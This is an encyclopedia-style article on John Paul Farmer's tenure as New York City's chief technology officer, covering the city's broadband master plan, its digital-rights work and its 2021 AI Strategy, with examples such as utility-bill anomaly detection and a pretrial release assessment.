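# John Paul Farmer: New York City's chief technology officer and their views on AI

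## Farmer's career and the powers of the office

John Paul Farmer is an American technology executive who served as chief technology officer (CTO) of New York City from June 2019 until January 2022. He ran the Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer (the Office of the CTO), a policy and programme office of about two dozen people under Mayor Bill de Blasio. On 13 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the office published the New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AI Strategy), a 116-page document and the city's first on the subject.

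Farmer's tenure matters to people who study AI governance mainly because of that timing. New York, a city of more than eight million people, tried to work out an approach to AI before most of its residents had used a chatbot. Farmer led the attempt and could advise city agencies, but mostly could not give them orders.

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program works out rules from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or services, or helps officials make them. It can work without AI, for example by using a fixed formula to rank families for a housing place. A translation program can use machine learning without being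 an automated decision system, because it makes no decisions about people. The city also has an official category for reporting decision software, the algorithmic tool, which only partly overlaps with AI.

### From the White House to Microsoft

Before entering government, Farmer spent two seasons as a shortstop in rookie-league baseball and later worked at the banks Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse, StateScoop reported in *New York City hires Obama administration tech adviser as CTO* (April 2019). Farmer worked at the White House from 2010 to 2014, according to StateTech's *Q&A* (2020). Farmer started there as a health-care adviser, around the passage of the Affordable Care Act. While there, Farmer helped bring Blue Button, a tool for downloading one's own medical records, to millions of federal employees, according to the speaker biographies for *Civic Innovation*, a 2013 Institute for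 Education panel.

Farmer's second White House job was senior adviser for innovation in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. There Farmer helped found, and then led, the Presidential Innovation Fellows. The programme recruited technologists and entrepreneurs from companies, nonprofits and universities and placed them in federal agencies for a limited time to work on particular projects. Jacqueline Kazil, a software developer who had built data projects at *The Washington Post*, went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency to work on disaster response. Adam Dole came from the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and joined the Department of Health and Human Services to work on Blue Button. Scott Wu, an investor, went to the government's foreign aid agency.

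The first fellows started in 2012, and by April 2019 the programme had reached its eighth cohort. It nearly ended in January 2017. According to *New CTO has history of government work*, an article in the New York politics magazine City & State, the bill to extend it passed at the last minute and was the last that President Obama signed. The magazine gave Farmer sole credit for creating the programme, but StateScoop counted him as one of several developers and the mayor's own 2019 announcement used the word "co-creating", so shared credit is the safer account. The programme changes an agency by putting skilled people inside it, without giving anyone outside the agency new power over it.

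Farmer left for Microsoft in 2014 and became its director of technology and civic innovation in New York, with a team that built projects alongside city agencies, universities and nonprofits. *Progress in New York City*, Farmer's early 2018 post on a company blog, describes some of this work. One project, built with the nonprofit DataKind for the city's road-safety programme, Vision Zero, let the Department of Transportation simulate how a new speed limit or lane width might affect safety before changing any street. Another used Microsoft Translator, a machine-learning product, to help residents deal with the city in their own language. Farmer noted that 49% of New York households speak a language other than English at home, and argued that the software could translate at a tiny fraction of the usual cost, including in places where the city had never been able to afford translation. The post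 is an early example of Farmer treating AI as a way to widen access to public services.

Microsoft also ran the Tech Jobs Academy, a four-month course, with the city's job-training programme for the technology industry and a college of the City University of New York. It trained people, many of them without a degree, for jobs managing servers and cloud systems. Farmer wrote that participants' average income rose from $9,000 to $47,000 a year. His post has no count of graduates and no comparison with similar people who did not take the course, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from the training. He acknowledged that some of the Microsoft projects were still pilots and had not yet reached any scale.

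### The appointment

De Blasio announced Farmer's appointment on 23 April 2019, and Farmer started on 3 June. The city had been without a permanent CTO since Miguel Gamiño left in April 2018. Alby Bocanegra, previously a deputy chief of staff in the Mayor's Office of Operations, had filled in. In the New York City Mayor's Office press release, *Mayor de Blasio Appoints John Paul Farmer as Chief Technology Officer* (2019), Farmer promised to make technology benefit people "in every borough, from every walk of life."

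A few weeks into the job, Farmer gave an interview to City & State, published as *Tackling tech challenges, from the White House to City Hall*. The magazine's introduction said the move from Microsoft was not unique, "given the tech sector's embrace of a revolving door" between business and government, and noted that Gamiño was by then an executive at Mastercard. Critics of the revolving door usually worry that officials will favour the companies they came from or hope to join next. City & State did not accuse Farmer of this. Asked how the Microsoft years would help, Farmer put relationships first, citing existing contacts in city government and the local technology industry. Those contacts probably did make for a faster start, but they are also the kind of ties that concern critics.

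### What the Office of the CTO could and could not do

When Farmer arrived, the Office of the CTO mostly published guidance and ran small projects. It held open competitions, called NYCx Challenges, in which companies and researchers proposed solutions to urban problems. It had written guidelines for the "internet of things" (sensors and other devices that send data over the internet), and more than 35 cities had signed on to them. It also looked for ways other agencies could use these devices.

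By the end of Farmer's tenure, the office had grouped its work under four headings: broadband, digital services, "inclusive innovation", and emerging technology and society, which included AI. NYC CTO's *2021 Impact Report* (2021) describes New York's municipal government as the largest in the country. The report lists 24 staff in the office, including Farmer, and only one of them, Neal Parikh, had AI in the job title. The office had more influence over broadband. In his signed message in the report, Farmer describes the office as directing a $157 million investment under its Internet Master Plan.

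The CTO could recommend policy and strategy but had little authority to change how other agencies used technology, City & State reported in *Could Eric Adams' new tech chief bring NYC out of the dark ages?* (2021). Matthew Fraser, whom the incoming mayor had just chosen as the next CTO, told the magazine that the existing job had "a limited scope" and was "more about policy than anything else". Fraser was about to take over a much bigger version of the post and had some reason to make the old one look small. But Rohit Aggarwala, who was outside government as a senior fellow at Cornell Tech's Urban Tech Hub, held a similar view, telling the magazine that the city had divided authority so thoroughly that only the mayor had power over all of its technology policies.

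Most of the city's technology infrastructure belonged to the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications, which maintained systems for agencies across the city and had its own commissioner. Another body, Cyber Command, handled most cybersecurity. The city's technology agencies did not all report to the same deputy mayor.

Farmer's account of the job in the June 2019 interview is consistent with this. Asked how to get agencies to adopt technology, Farmer talked about people and about encouraging more technologists "to actually go serve a tour of duty" inside government, which was also the idea behind the White House fellowship. Farmer also described good relations with City Hall "from the mayor on down" and hoped to do more with the technology department than either office could do alone. For an official in this position, most of the available power came from such relationships.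 They were also temporary, as Farmer acknowledged in saying that the chief technology officer served at the pleasure of the mayor and that a new administration would arrive in a few years.

### Who was in charge of algorithms

The city's rules for automated decision systems originated outside Farmer's office, before his tenure. The City Council passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which required the mayor to convene a task force on how agencies used these systems. De Blasio did so in May 2018, and the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) delivered its report in November 2019.

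The statutory definition was broad, covering any "computerized implementations of algorithms", with or without AI, that agencies used "to make or assist in making decisions". An algorithm is a set of steps for working something out, so much ordinary office software might qualify. The task force observed that many city employees use Microsoft Excel every day to record and analyse data. It also found the word "decision" hard to define, since one action by an agency may follow from a series of smaller choices.

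The task force had six questions to answer:

- Which systems should come under its recommended procedures?
- How could a person affected by a decision get an explanation of it?
- How could the city find out whether a system fell disproportionately on people of a particular race, age, sex, disability or other protected group?
- What should happen when such a system harmed someone?
- What should the public be able to learn about each system?
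- Could the city archive the systems and their data?

The members included officials from the police, education, transportation and social services departments, and outside researchers such as Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft Research. They agreed that the city needed to build its capacity, talk to the public more and set up formal management of these systems. They disagreed on some points, and all of their recommendations were advisory.

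The task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, which deals with efficiency across government. The co-chairs were Kelly Jin, the chief analytics officer and head of the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, and Brittny Saunders of the city's Commission on Human Rights. The Office of the CTO had no seat, and it is not among the dozen city offices that the task force thanked for briefings and advice. This may be partly because the office had no permanent head for most of the task force's life, and Farmer had been in the job for only five months when the report came out.

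De Blasio responded on 19 November 2019 by signing the New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019), which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer (the Algorithms Officer). City & State's *Why New York City is getting an algorithms officer* (2019) explained that the post was meant to keep error and bias in automated decisions from hurting New Yorkers. The officer would write guidelines for agencies and advise them centrally on algorithms. De Blasio put the post in the Mayor's Office of Operations, again outside Farmer's office, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019). In January 2022 the next mayor abolished the post through the New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order 3* (2022) and gave its work to the new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI).

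From late 2019 the city had one official for policy on algorithms and another, Farmer, whose office would write the AI strategy, though the two subjects overlap heavily. Farmer's office could set out principles for AI across the whole government, but the algorithms official was responsible for guiding agencies on the algorithms they already used.

### Leaving City Hall

Mayor-elect Eric Adams named Fraser as the next CTO on 21 December 2021, according to Caribbean American Weekly's *Mayor-elect Adams Appoints Matt Fraser as Chief Technology Officer* (2021). Farmer sent a farewell email on 23 December. He planned to leave after the new year, when Adams took office, and to spend the next few weeks on the handover, StateScoop reported in *New York City CTO John Paul Farmer announces exit*. Wray (2022), in *New York City's former CTO joins broadband start-up*, gave January as the end of Farmer's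 service. Farmer had been CTO for about two years and seven months. Fraser was in the post by 19 January 2022, the date of the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Creates More Efficient Government by Consolidating City Tech Agencies* (2022).

On 1 March 2022, WeLink (2022), a Utah-based broadband company, announced that Farmer had joined as chief innovation officer and president of WeLink Cities. WeLink connects homes by radio through small receivers, which avoids digging up streets to lay cable. Farmer told Wray that broadband "is to the 21st century what electricity was to the 20th". In Washington, WeLink offered to invest up to $100 million in low-income areas of other American cities, according to a release from the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer.

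This was another revolving-door move, this time from government to industry. Within about two months of leaving office, Farmer, who had overseen New York's broadband plan, was pitching WeLink's broadband to cities. The concern is somewhat weaker because WeLink did not serve New York at the time. Its four American markets were Las Vegas, Henderson, Tucson and Phoenix.

Qwoted's speaker list for a smart-city conference in April 2025 still identified Farmer as president of WeLink. By the end of that year, he had left WeLink and was global head of public sector at Stripe, the payments company, according to Smart Cities Connect's conference biography, *John Paul Farmer*. He is in charge of Stripe's partnerships with governments.

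Farmer is also president of Tomorrow.City USA, a conference on urban technology. The first edition was held in West Palm Beach, Florida, on 14 and 15 April 2026 and replaced the earlier Smart City Expo series, as its organiser explained in Fira de Barcelona's *Tomorrow.City USA explores an urban future that is shaping our present*. Although Farmer is president, a release from the City of West Palm Beach names Aarti Tandon as chief executive. The speaker list in Cities Today's *Tomorrow.City USA* gives both his Stripe and Tomorrow.City jobs. It is the latest dated evidence for either job, so he probably still held both in late 2026.

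Two smaller affiliations are harder to date. Farmer was already a scholar of Penn IUR, the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Urban Research, while serving as CTO, and now claims the title of fellow. The institute's online profile of Farmer still lists the WeLink job as current, so it is weak evidence of Farmer's status there in 2026. Farmer also claims a seat on the board of Sand Technologies, which sells AI and data science to utilities, telecommunications firms and health-care providers, and more recently to American municipalities. Farmer is the only source for the board seat. If it is current, it is the only post on the list at a company whose main business is AI.

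## Farmer's case for equitable access and public-interest technology

In interviews during his first year as CTO, Farmer argued that online services that worked well could help government win back public trust, but that they could not be fair while many residents lacked a decent internet connection. The Office of the CTO built several programmes on these ideas before it published anything like an AI strategy.

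### Trust and the digital divide

In June 2019 Farmer told City & State that nearly 30% of New Yorkers had no broadband at home, and called this an opportunity to make broadband universal. Farmer wanted agencies to innovate more like startups, but added that city government was "not a 'move fast and break things' environment", because it had to protect people's rights while it built things.

At a conference in Barcelona in November 2019, Farmer cited polls showing a steep fall in Americans' trust in government since the 1960s, and said that the gap between the service people get from companies and from government was "something we can fix". Trust "has to be backed up by action", Farmer said, according to StateScoop's *Digital services can restore trust in government, NYC official says*. Farmer acknowledged that the fall had many causes and gave no evidence that better services would reverse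 it. A resident might find it easy to renew a permit online and still distrust the mayor or the police. In April 2020, Farmer made a more modest claim, telling StateTech that good services were "one of the things that can help rebuild trust".

Farmer's clearest statement on fairness also comes from the April 2020 interview. Farmer argued that a company can ignore hard-to-reach people, but government "doesn't get to choose its customers", so if it moves services online, it has to make sure that everyone can get online. Farmer therefore said that closing the digital divide, the gap between people with and without good internet access, "cannot be separated from digital services". Farmer also raised, unprompted, the objection that people could go to a library. New York had more public computer centres than any other American city, Farmer said, but residents still needed affordable broadband at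 home and on their phones.

In Barcelona, Farmer had named infrastructure, affordability and inclusion as three reasons people stay offline. The inclusion problem, as Farmer described it, is that some people don't feel the internet is for them. New cables don't help people who can't pay the monthly bill, and lowering the bill does little for people who see no reason to go online. Much of the later fight over New York's broadband policy was about which of these problems mattered most.

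### The Internet Master Plan

The Office of the CTO published *The New York City Internet Master Plan* in January 2020. De Blasio signed the foreword, and consultants led by HR&A Advisors did much of the research, so the plan is better read as the office's document than as Farmer's own words. In a statement at the launch, quoted in Route Fifty's *NYC charts its path to universal broadband* (2020), Farmer told the private sector to "get serious about working with the City".

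Using 2017 census survey data, the office found that 29% of the city's households had no home broadband, 29% had no mobile broadband, and 18% had neither. More than 1.5 million people lacked both, and 3.4 million lacked at least one. As many as 650,000 households had no subscription and no affordable service available. Among households in poverty, 46% had no home broadband, and paying for both home and mobile connections could take 10% of a household's monthly budget.

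The plan identified cost as the biggest barrier and attributed much of it to weak competition. Areas with three or more home broadband companies had average household incomes 50% higher than areas with only two. The office proposed that the city help build the most expensive part of the network, fibre-optic cable to nearly every street intersection, and let many companies share it. Any company could then extend the connection from the corner to a pole or building, by cable or by radio. Small companies could enter the market without digging up whole neighbourhoods, and competition would, in theory, push prices down.

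Companies would also need rooftops, light poles and other public property, but 17 agencies controlled the roughly 11,000 sites. The office proposed the Universal Solicitation for Broadband, a single call for proposals in which a company could ask for property belonging to several agencies at once. This was a sensible approach because the office could coordinate agencies but could rarely order them to act.

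The office estimated that the network would cost $2.1 billion if the city had to build all of it new. Community Networks' *Rebooted*, a 2026 article that favours municipal networks, calls this a commitment, but the plan explicitly left open how much the city would invest. The plan's headline forecasts of up to 165,000 new jobs and $142 billion in extra output by 2045 were a best case that assumed every supporting policy was in place. They left out the cost of achieving those gains, so they can't show whether the network was worth building.

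The plan also had no deadline. In 2015 de Blasio's administration had promised internet access for everyone by 2025, but it dropped that date in 2019. *De Blasio Announces Ambitious Plan*, a January 2020 news story, reported that Farmer blamed changes in the federal government under President Trump and said the city would go ahead without federal help. "We're not letting that dissuade us," he said. Gotham Gazette's *In Fits and Starts, De Blasio Moves Toward Internet Goal* reported that advocates liked the plan but wondered why it had taken de Blasio six years. Most of that delay came before Farmer became chief technology officer.

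The city first set aside $70 million for the network, according to StateScoop's *New York City's internet master plan is on hold*. In the summer of 2020, de Blasio moved $87 million from the police budget, bringing the total to $157 million, about 7% of the estimated cost of the full network. The city aimed to offer service at $15 a month to 600,000 people in neighbourhoods hit hard by the pandemic.

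Eric Adams, then Brooklyn's borough president, was one of the politicians who thought this was too little. In *Bridging Digital Divide*, Adams and Kallos (2020) called the $157 million a step in the right direction but complained that it would leave half of the city's public housing residents without internet.

A pilot brought free or cheap service to 18 public housing developments. In autumn 2021, a few months before Farmer left, the city chose a dozen companies to build the larger network and now promised it would reach up to 1.6 million people within 36 months, according to the Benton Institute's *New York City Launches Internet Master Plan to Close the Digital Divide*.

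### Cancellation and revival

Adams became mayor in January 2022, and the work stopped. That September his administration launched a different programme, Big Apple Connect, which would give free internet and basic cable television to 300,000 public housing residents by the end of 2023, Wray (2022) reported. The city would pay two large cable companies, Altice and Charter, whose lines already ran into the buildings.

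At a City Council hearing the same day, an OTI official, Brett Sikoff, said the Master Plan was on hold to avoid duplicating other work. According to Government Technology, he also said that, as far as he knew, none of the $157 million had gone to Big Apple Connect. The money was still unspent in October, and several people who had worked on the plan told City & State (2022) that the city was missing a chance to build public infrastructure and bring in new companies.

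The city told the companies in November that it had cancelled the solicitation, but it made no public announcement. Gothamist broke the news in *NYC kills 'Internet Master Plan' for universal, public web access* (2022). Fraser, Farmer's successor, told Gothamist that the plan moved too slowly and made too little use of the cables the city already had. Fraser argued that people needed help at once and that "long-term monolithic programs" could not provide it. Fraser said the money was in a "holding state" and that a replacement would follow.

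The co-founder of one company, Younity, said that it had only postponed hiring but that others had already bought fibre. Fraser promised that the local firms in the pilot could keep serving their buildings, but that seems not to have held everywhere. Community Networks describes one case, citing a 2026 report by the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog. People's Choice Communications, a worker-owned cooperative founded by former employees of Charter's Spectrum brand, had connected 2,500 residents of the Melrose Houses in the Bronx. After Big Apple Connect arrived, the city cancelled the cooperative's contract and told it to take down equipment it had paid for itself. The residents got service from Spectrum instead.

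The Master Plan also faces a serious objection. ACLP, a telecommunications policy institute at New York Law School, told the City Council that broadband was already available to 99.98% of the city's households. If so, most people who are offline have a cable nearby, and building another would be an expensive way to help them and slower than a subsidy. But the Office of the CTO, which had never claimed that most homes were out of reach of a cable, argued that bills would stay high while so few companies competed. In that case, a subsidy would have to continue indefinitely.

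Big Apple Connect has some of that problem. By September 2025 it covered about 330,000 public housing residents, far more than Farmer's plan ever connected, and the city had just renewed it for three more years, according to a mayoral release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). But the programme was costing $38 million a year, according to New York City Council's *Chair Gutiérrez Grills OTI Over Lack of Broadband Strategy* (2025), and it did not serve poor households outside public housing. Four years of it would cost about as much as the $157 million that de Blasio had set aside for infrastructure.

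In October 2025 the Council passed Local Law 153, which requires OTI to write a new internet master plan, according to the NYC Public Advocate. The final version is due by 1 May 2027, according to ACLP's *Why New York City Should Not Build a Municipal Broadband Network*. By 19 November 2026, nearly seven years after Farmer's office published its plan, the city, now under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, had released a draft and was again asking residents to comment. Langston (2026), in *This week in NYC's #CivicTech*, quotes the city describing the draft as "still preliminary and unfunded".

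Two of the chosen vendors, Stuart Reid and Douglas Frasier, told Gothamist they weren't surprised by the cancellation. They had worked on city technology for more than two decades, and Frasier had counted eight commissioners in 25 years. He said new leaders tend to act as if nothing before them worked. Farmer's office had designed a network that would take decades to finish, but had about two years before the mayor who supported it left office.

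### The Innovation Fellows

Farmer also promoted public-interest technology, technical work that serves the public and is often done by specialists who work in government temporarily, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows. In the summer of 2020, the Office of the CTO tried a much shorter fellowship, the NYC[x] Innovation Fellows, with the volunteer organisation U.S. Digital Response. Former federal technology officials and industry veterans had founded U.S. Digital Response that March.

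The first cohort's fourteen technologists worked in three teams for eight weeks. One team built a dashboard for tracking hate crimes across the city. Another used machine learning to translate city information into several languages, an idea similar to the Microsoft project Farmer had praised in 2018. The third mapped property and equipment that could support universal broadband. Two of Farmer's deputies, Katherine Benjamin and Alexis Wichowski, directed the programme, according to the NYC Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *New York City Celebrates First Cohort of NYC[x] Innovation Fellows* (2020).

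Some fellows had jobs at companies with an interest in how cities use technology, including Facebook and Sidewalk Labs. U.S. Digital Response prohibited volunteers from using their work to further personal or professional interests.

In the press release of 9 October 2020, Farmer said that New Yorkers would "benefit for years to come" from the fellows' products. The first sprint had only just ended, so it was far too early to know, and it is unclear whether the agencies kept using any of the three tools. Once the developers leave, someone has to add new reports to a hate-crime dashboard and check a translation program's health warnings for errors. The broadband map probably lost much of its purpose when the city cancelled the Master Plan. But the office thought well enough of the format to arrange a second cohort, from November 2020 to January 2021.

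Farmer's office also drew on outside experts through its NYCx Challenges. In one, it sought ways to protect the data held by New York's 240,000 small businesses, most of which have ten or fewer employees and little money for security. Farmer told StateTech that the office received 169 responses from 18 countries and that three winners were to receive $1 million from venture capital firms.

### Digital rights and connected sensors

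Getting people online also exposes them to new risks, because websites and apps collect data about them. In Barcelona, Farmer said teaching computer science in schools would not be enough, because adults were agreeing to privacy policies they might not understand. Farmer wanted the city to explain those policies and press for stronger digital rights.

Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, applied to technology. In April 2020, Farmer called them "human rights in the internet age" and said every agency offering services online had to respect them. The AI Strategy later used the concept.

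New York's work on digital rights began before Farmer became CTO. In November 2018, the city founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights with Amsterdam and Barcelona. *Former Obama advisor appointed CTO of New York City* (Andrews, 2019) reports that Alby Bocanegra, then the interim CTO, was instrumental in setting it up and expected Farmer to continue the work. A year after the founding, Farmer reported that the coalition had grown to 50 cities. Its principles include equitable internet access, privacy and transparency, and the founders modelled them on United Nations goals. The coalition describes itself as a network of cities that help one another, and a resident would need to rely on some other law if their city ignored the principles.

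Principles this general leave officials to work out details such as how long to keep a video recording or how to test a program for bias. On 18 and 19 March 2021, the Office of the CTO brought officials from nine other cities together online with researchers from 27 universities and research institutions. Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *CC4DR Convenes Applied Digital Rights Initiative* (2021) lists the projects they discussed, including facial recognition in public spaces, inventories of the AI that cities use, and AI and racial justice. In a statement, Farmer said officials had to understand both the benefits of new technologies and their "possible unintended consequences".

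Neal Parikh, the office's director of AI, helped organise the meeting and said that in this area "clear answers are not always available". In StateScoop's *Cities, universities share projects on privacy, algorithmic bias*, Parikh said that cities would learn from the researchers and from each other, and expected officials to follow up with researchers who had shown interest in their projects. The praise in the press release comes from organisers and participants, so it is weak evidence that any city changed its practices.

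Another topic was privacy and algorithmic bias in environmental sensing. Algorithmic bias is a pattern of software errors that puts some groups of people at a disadvantage. Farmer's office was also interested in sensors and published an Internet of Things Strategy the same month.

Rules for sensors are a natural first step towards rules for AI, because sensors supply much of the data that AI systems use. Suppose a city puts cameras on street corners and uses a machine-learning program to count cyclists. The same pictures could later help identify the riders. If most of the cameras are in Manhattan, the program may count badly in the Bronx, and the city could build its bike lanes in the wrong places. Before it buys the first camera, the city has to decide where the cameras will go, how long it will keep the pictures and who may see them.

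## Farmer's case for AI in city government

Farmer set out a case for AI in October 2021, when the Office of the CTO published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The case in Farmer's own words is short, consisting of a one-page signed foreword, an interview with StateScoop and some launch statements. The rest of the strategy is the office's work.

In the foreword, Farmer predicted that AI would matter as much in this century as the internet did in the last one and electricity in the one before. If AI does become that important, New York can't opt out, because companies and universities will make choices about it that affect residents whatever City Hall does. Farmer's advice for preparing the city had four parts:

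- Decision-makers should learn what AI is.
- Digital rights should govern how the city uses it.
- The city should repair its data before it buys AI.
- The city should form partnerships with outside experts, because much of the expertise will stay outside government.

Farmer also presented the AI Strategy as a continuation of the office's plans for broadband and connected sensors, in a first-person announcement in the Institute for Education's *IFE Steward CTO NYC John Paul Farmer announces the NYC AI Strategy*. The announcement opens with nearly the same sentences as the office's executive summary, so Farmer may not have written all of it.

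### How the office made the AI Strategy

The office, whose AI work Neal Parikh directed, interviewed people from more than 20 city agencies, including the police department and the Taxi and Limousine Commission, and from more than 30 outside organisations. Outside government, it consulted critics of the technology, such as the AI Now Institute and Data for Black Lives, and companies that build it, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy also held an early session where the city's team took comments. The office left wider public consultation until after publication.

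It sorted what it had heard into five themes: the city's data, its uses of AI, governance, partnerships, and business, education and the workforce.

Hendrix (2021) reported in *The Sunday Show* that several experts praised the result. DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States, called it "a major step forward". Mutale Nkonde of the nonprofit AI for the People and Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter also praised it, but the office had consulted Nkonde's organisation and Chowdhury's team while writing it, so their reviews were not independent.

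### Understanding AI before buying it

Farmer wrote in the foreword that the public and "some key decision makers" did not yet understand AI well. To address this, the office included a 31-page primer at the back of the AI Strategy, which follows an imaginary mortgage lender building a machine-learning system.

The lender first decides what the system should produce, perhaps a yes or no for each application. It collects past applications and corrects errors in the records. Then it picks a model, essentially a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training program adjusts those numbers until the formula's answers come close to the past decisions. Finally, the lender tests the model on applications it kept out of training.

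A buyer who knows these steps can see why a vendor's claim of "99% accurate" means little by itself. The figure depends on which applications the vendor used for the test, and it doesn't distinguish between refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one. A lender could avoid every bad loan by refusing everybody, but it would also turn away every good borrower.

The office cited a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. This supports Farmer's first point, because many city agencies buy their AI from vendors and can also end up with a model that works poorly. Some agency officials told the office they wanted central help with these purchases. One idea was a standard contract clause covering AI that malfunctions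 or behaves unethically.

An official can learn from a primer to ask for an independent test, but judging the results usually takes a specialist, and some agencies had none.

### Digital rights and their conflicts

Farmer wrote in the foreword that "in the age of AI, digital rights are human rights," and repeated the line in the launch statement. Farmer also said in the statement that AI had to be "both productive and fair".

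The office was more cautious in the body of the AI Strategy. It noted that people broadly agree on principles such as privacy and fairness but haven't settled what those principles require in a real project, and that the principles often conflict. For instance, checking whether a lending model discriminates by race requires collecting data on applicants' race, which reduces their privacy.

Fairness alone has dozens of definitions. The lender could hide race from the model, but American banks long refused loans to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race, so a postcode still partly reveals an applicant's race. It could approve the same share of applicants from every group, but it might then lend to people who can't repay. Or it could try to narrow the racial gap in home ownership. A system that is fair by one of these standards can be unfair by another, and the office concluded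 that choosing between them was a policy decision that engineers should not make alone.

The office even wrote that "none of these rights can be taken to be a universal good." This fits awkwardly with Farmer's slogan, since people usually call something a human right to make it non-negotiable. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because governments may limit some human rights, including privacy, for good enough reasons. But the slogan doesn't help an agency decide how much privacy to give up for a fairness test.

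### Repairing the data first

Farmer was most concrete about data. "You can't slap AI on something if the data itself isn't ready," Farmer said in StateScoop's *New York CTO publishes AI strategy guide*, adding that the data had to be representative.

Much of the city's data was not ready for analysis. For example, New York has an identification number for buildings, but not every agency used it. If one agency files its records by building number and another by street address, someone has to match them before an official can check whether, say, buildings with many heating complaints also have more fires. The office warned that organisations often hire data scientists or AI experts before paying for this kind of work.

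Getting representative data is a separate problem. The office pointed out that an online-only survey could exclude the nearly 40% of New Yorkers without adequate internet access. This connects Farmer's case for AI to the earlier case for broadband, because people offline are likely to be missing from the data, and a model may then work worse for them.

This is probably the strongest part of Farmer's case, because the repairs are useful even if the city never buys any AI. In one pilot, the Department of Finance used three-dimensional laser maps to find new construction that its assessors had missed and permit records didn't include. The office estimated that each new round of mapping could lead to about $10 million in changes to property assessments.

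### Relying on outside experts

Farmer told StateScoop that however much AI knowledge the city brought into government, "there's going to be so much more outside", in universities, research laboratories and businesses. The same idea had shaped the White House fellowship and the Innovation Fellows.

The office found that city agencies and researchers wanted to work together but struggled to arrange it. Legal approval could be slow, academic calendars did not fit the agencies' deadlines, and outsiders often could not tell whom to call. The office proposed one central team to match agencies with researchers. It also recommended building on Town+Gown, a city programme with a standing contract that let any agency commission research from 15 academic institutions.

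Budget problems can stall such partnerships. In May 2019 the city asked for proposals for a Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence and planned to invest up to $7 million in its programmes with partners. It paused the project when the pandemic hit the budget.

They can also leave the city dependent on its suppliers. The office acknowledged that consultants may leave without passing on what they know, which can weaken an agency's control over its own systems. Google and Microsoft advised the city on its approach to AI while selling AI services, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. To reduce this dependence, the office also recommended training more city staff.

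### Monitoring systems and revising rules

The office's main argument on governance was that the city should keep checking AI systems for as long as it uses them. A machine-learning model can get worse without anyone changing it, because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from, so it needs more than the single review before launch that may be enough for many technologies. For example, a mortgage model may become less accurate when interest rates rise and different people apply. A model may also fit poorly from the start if a New York lender buys one that learned from loans in Florida.

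Retraining a lending model on its own results can worsen its bias. If the model favours people who already own homes, the lender will collect few new repayment records from first-time buyers. The next version may then approve even fewer of them, although many would have repaid.

These are good reasons for monitoring, but monitoring requires staff, data on outcomes and someone with the power to switch a system off. Farmer's office did not have that power. The Algorithms Officer had published a first list of 16 algorithmic tools at nine agencies and offices.

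The office also wanted the city to make policy by experiment. A working group of agencies that bought AI and agencies that wrote technology policy would revise the rules as they learned more. The office cited San Francisco as a warning about hasty rules. That city had to amend an ordinance on facial recognition after finding that it had banned ordinary smartphones.

San Francisco corrected its drafting mistake, so the example supports writing bans carefully rather than avoiding them, and the office did not argue against bans as such. Rules that a working group can easily revise also have drawbacks. Residents can usually enforce a law more easily than an internal guideline, and an "experimental" policy can let a city postpone a decision indefinitely. The office did not explain what result would lead the city to abandon a policy or a system.

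### Checking the energy bills

The office described several AI systems already in operation. New York City Cyber Command's models screened more than 11 billion events on the city's networks each day for attacks, more than any human team could handle. Another system checked the city's energy bills.

The Department of Citywide Administrative Services pays more than 15,000 electricity, gas and steam bills a month for the city. Staff had looked for irregular charges using reports from an older billing system, but the billing rules had too many special cases for conventional software. The department's programmers therefore trained a model on millions of past bills, weather data, and each building's age, size and use.

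The model predicts what the city should owe on each new bill, often to within cents. If the real bill differs from the prediction by more than 10%, the system flags it and a person investigates. In 2020 and 2021, the city used this method to find more than 100 anomalies among more than 300,000 bills and received $4.5 million in refunds.

Flagging possible utility overcharges is a good use of AI because the city gets money back, a person makes the final judgement, and a mistaken flag only wastes some of an employee's time. But the office gave no count of false alarms and did not estimate how many of the errors the older method would have caught, so the city might have recovered part of the $4.5 million anyway. The 10% threshold would also miss an 8% overcharge on a $100,000 bill, which would cost the city $8,000. And if a utility had overcharged a building for years, the model might have learned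 to treat the overcharge as normal.

### Advising judges on release before trial

The criminal courts provided a much more sensitive case. After an arrest, a judge may release a defendant without conditions, on a promise to return to court. New York's judges receive a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to return.

In 2019 the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency set out to update this score with outside researchers, including the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York. They wanted to reduce both the use of jail and the racial disparities in the assessment. Two research teams analysed the data independently, and a national panel of experts reviewed each step.

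Judges had released 65% of defendants without conditions. The researchers projected that the updated assessment would recommend unconditional release for 89%, with no increase in missed court dates. They also projected smaller racial differences in the recommendations and in how often the assessment wrongly rated people as likely to miss court.

Judges released 65% of people, while the assessment would recommend release for 89%. Judges are free to disagree with the recommendations, but if they followed every one, they would release 24 more people out of every 100.

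The forecast about court dates is also uncertain. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released, so researchers have to estimate this from similar defendants who went free. If the judges noticed something about the jailed defendants that was missing from the data, the estimate could be too optimistic.

The team published a plan for continued validation and monitored the outcomes. In the AI Strategy, the office treated the case as evidence that a careful project can measure and reduce human bias. Its supporting figures were projections, so they show that the design was promising but don't yet show that it worked. A proper check would compare the forecast with how many people actually returned to court under the new assessment, separately for each racial group.

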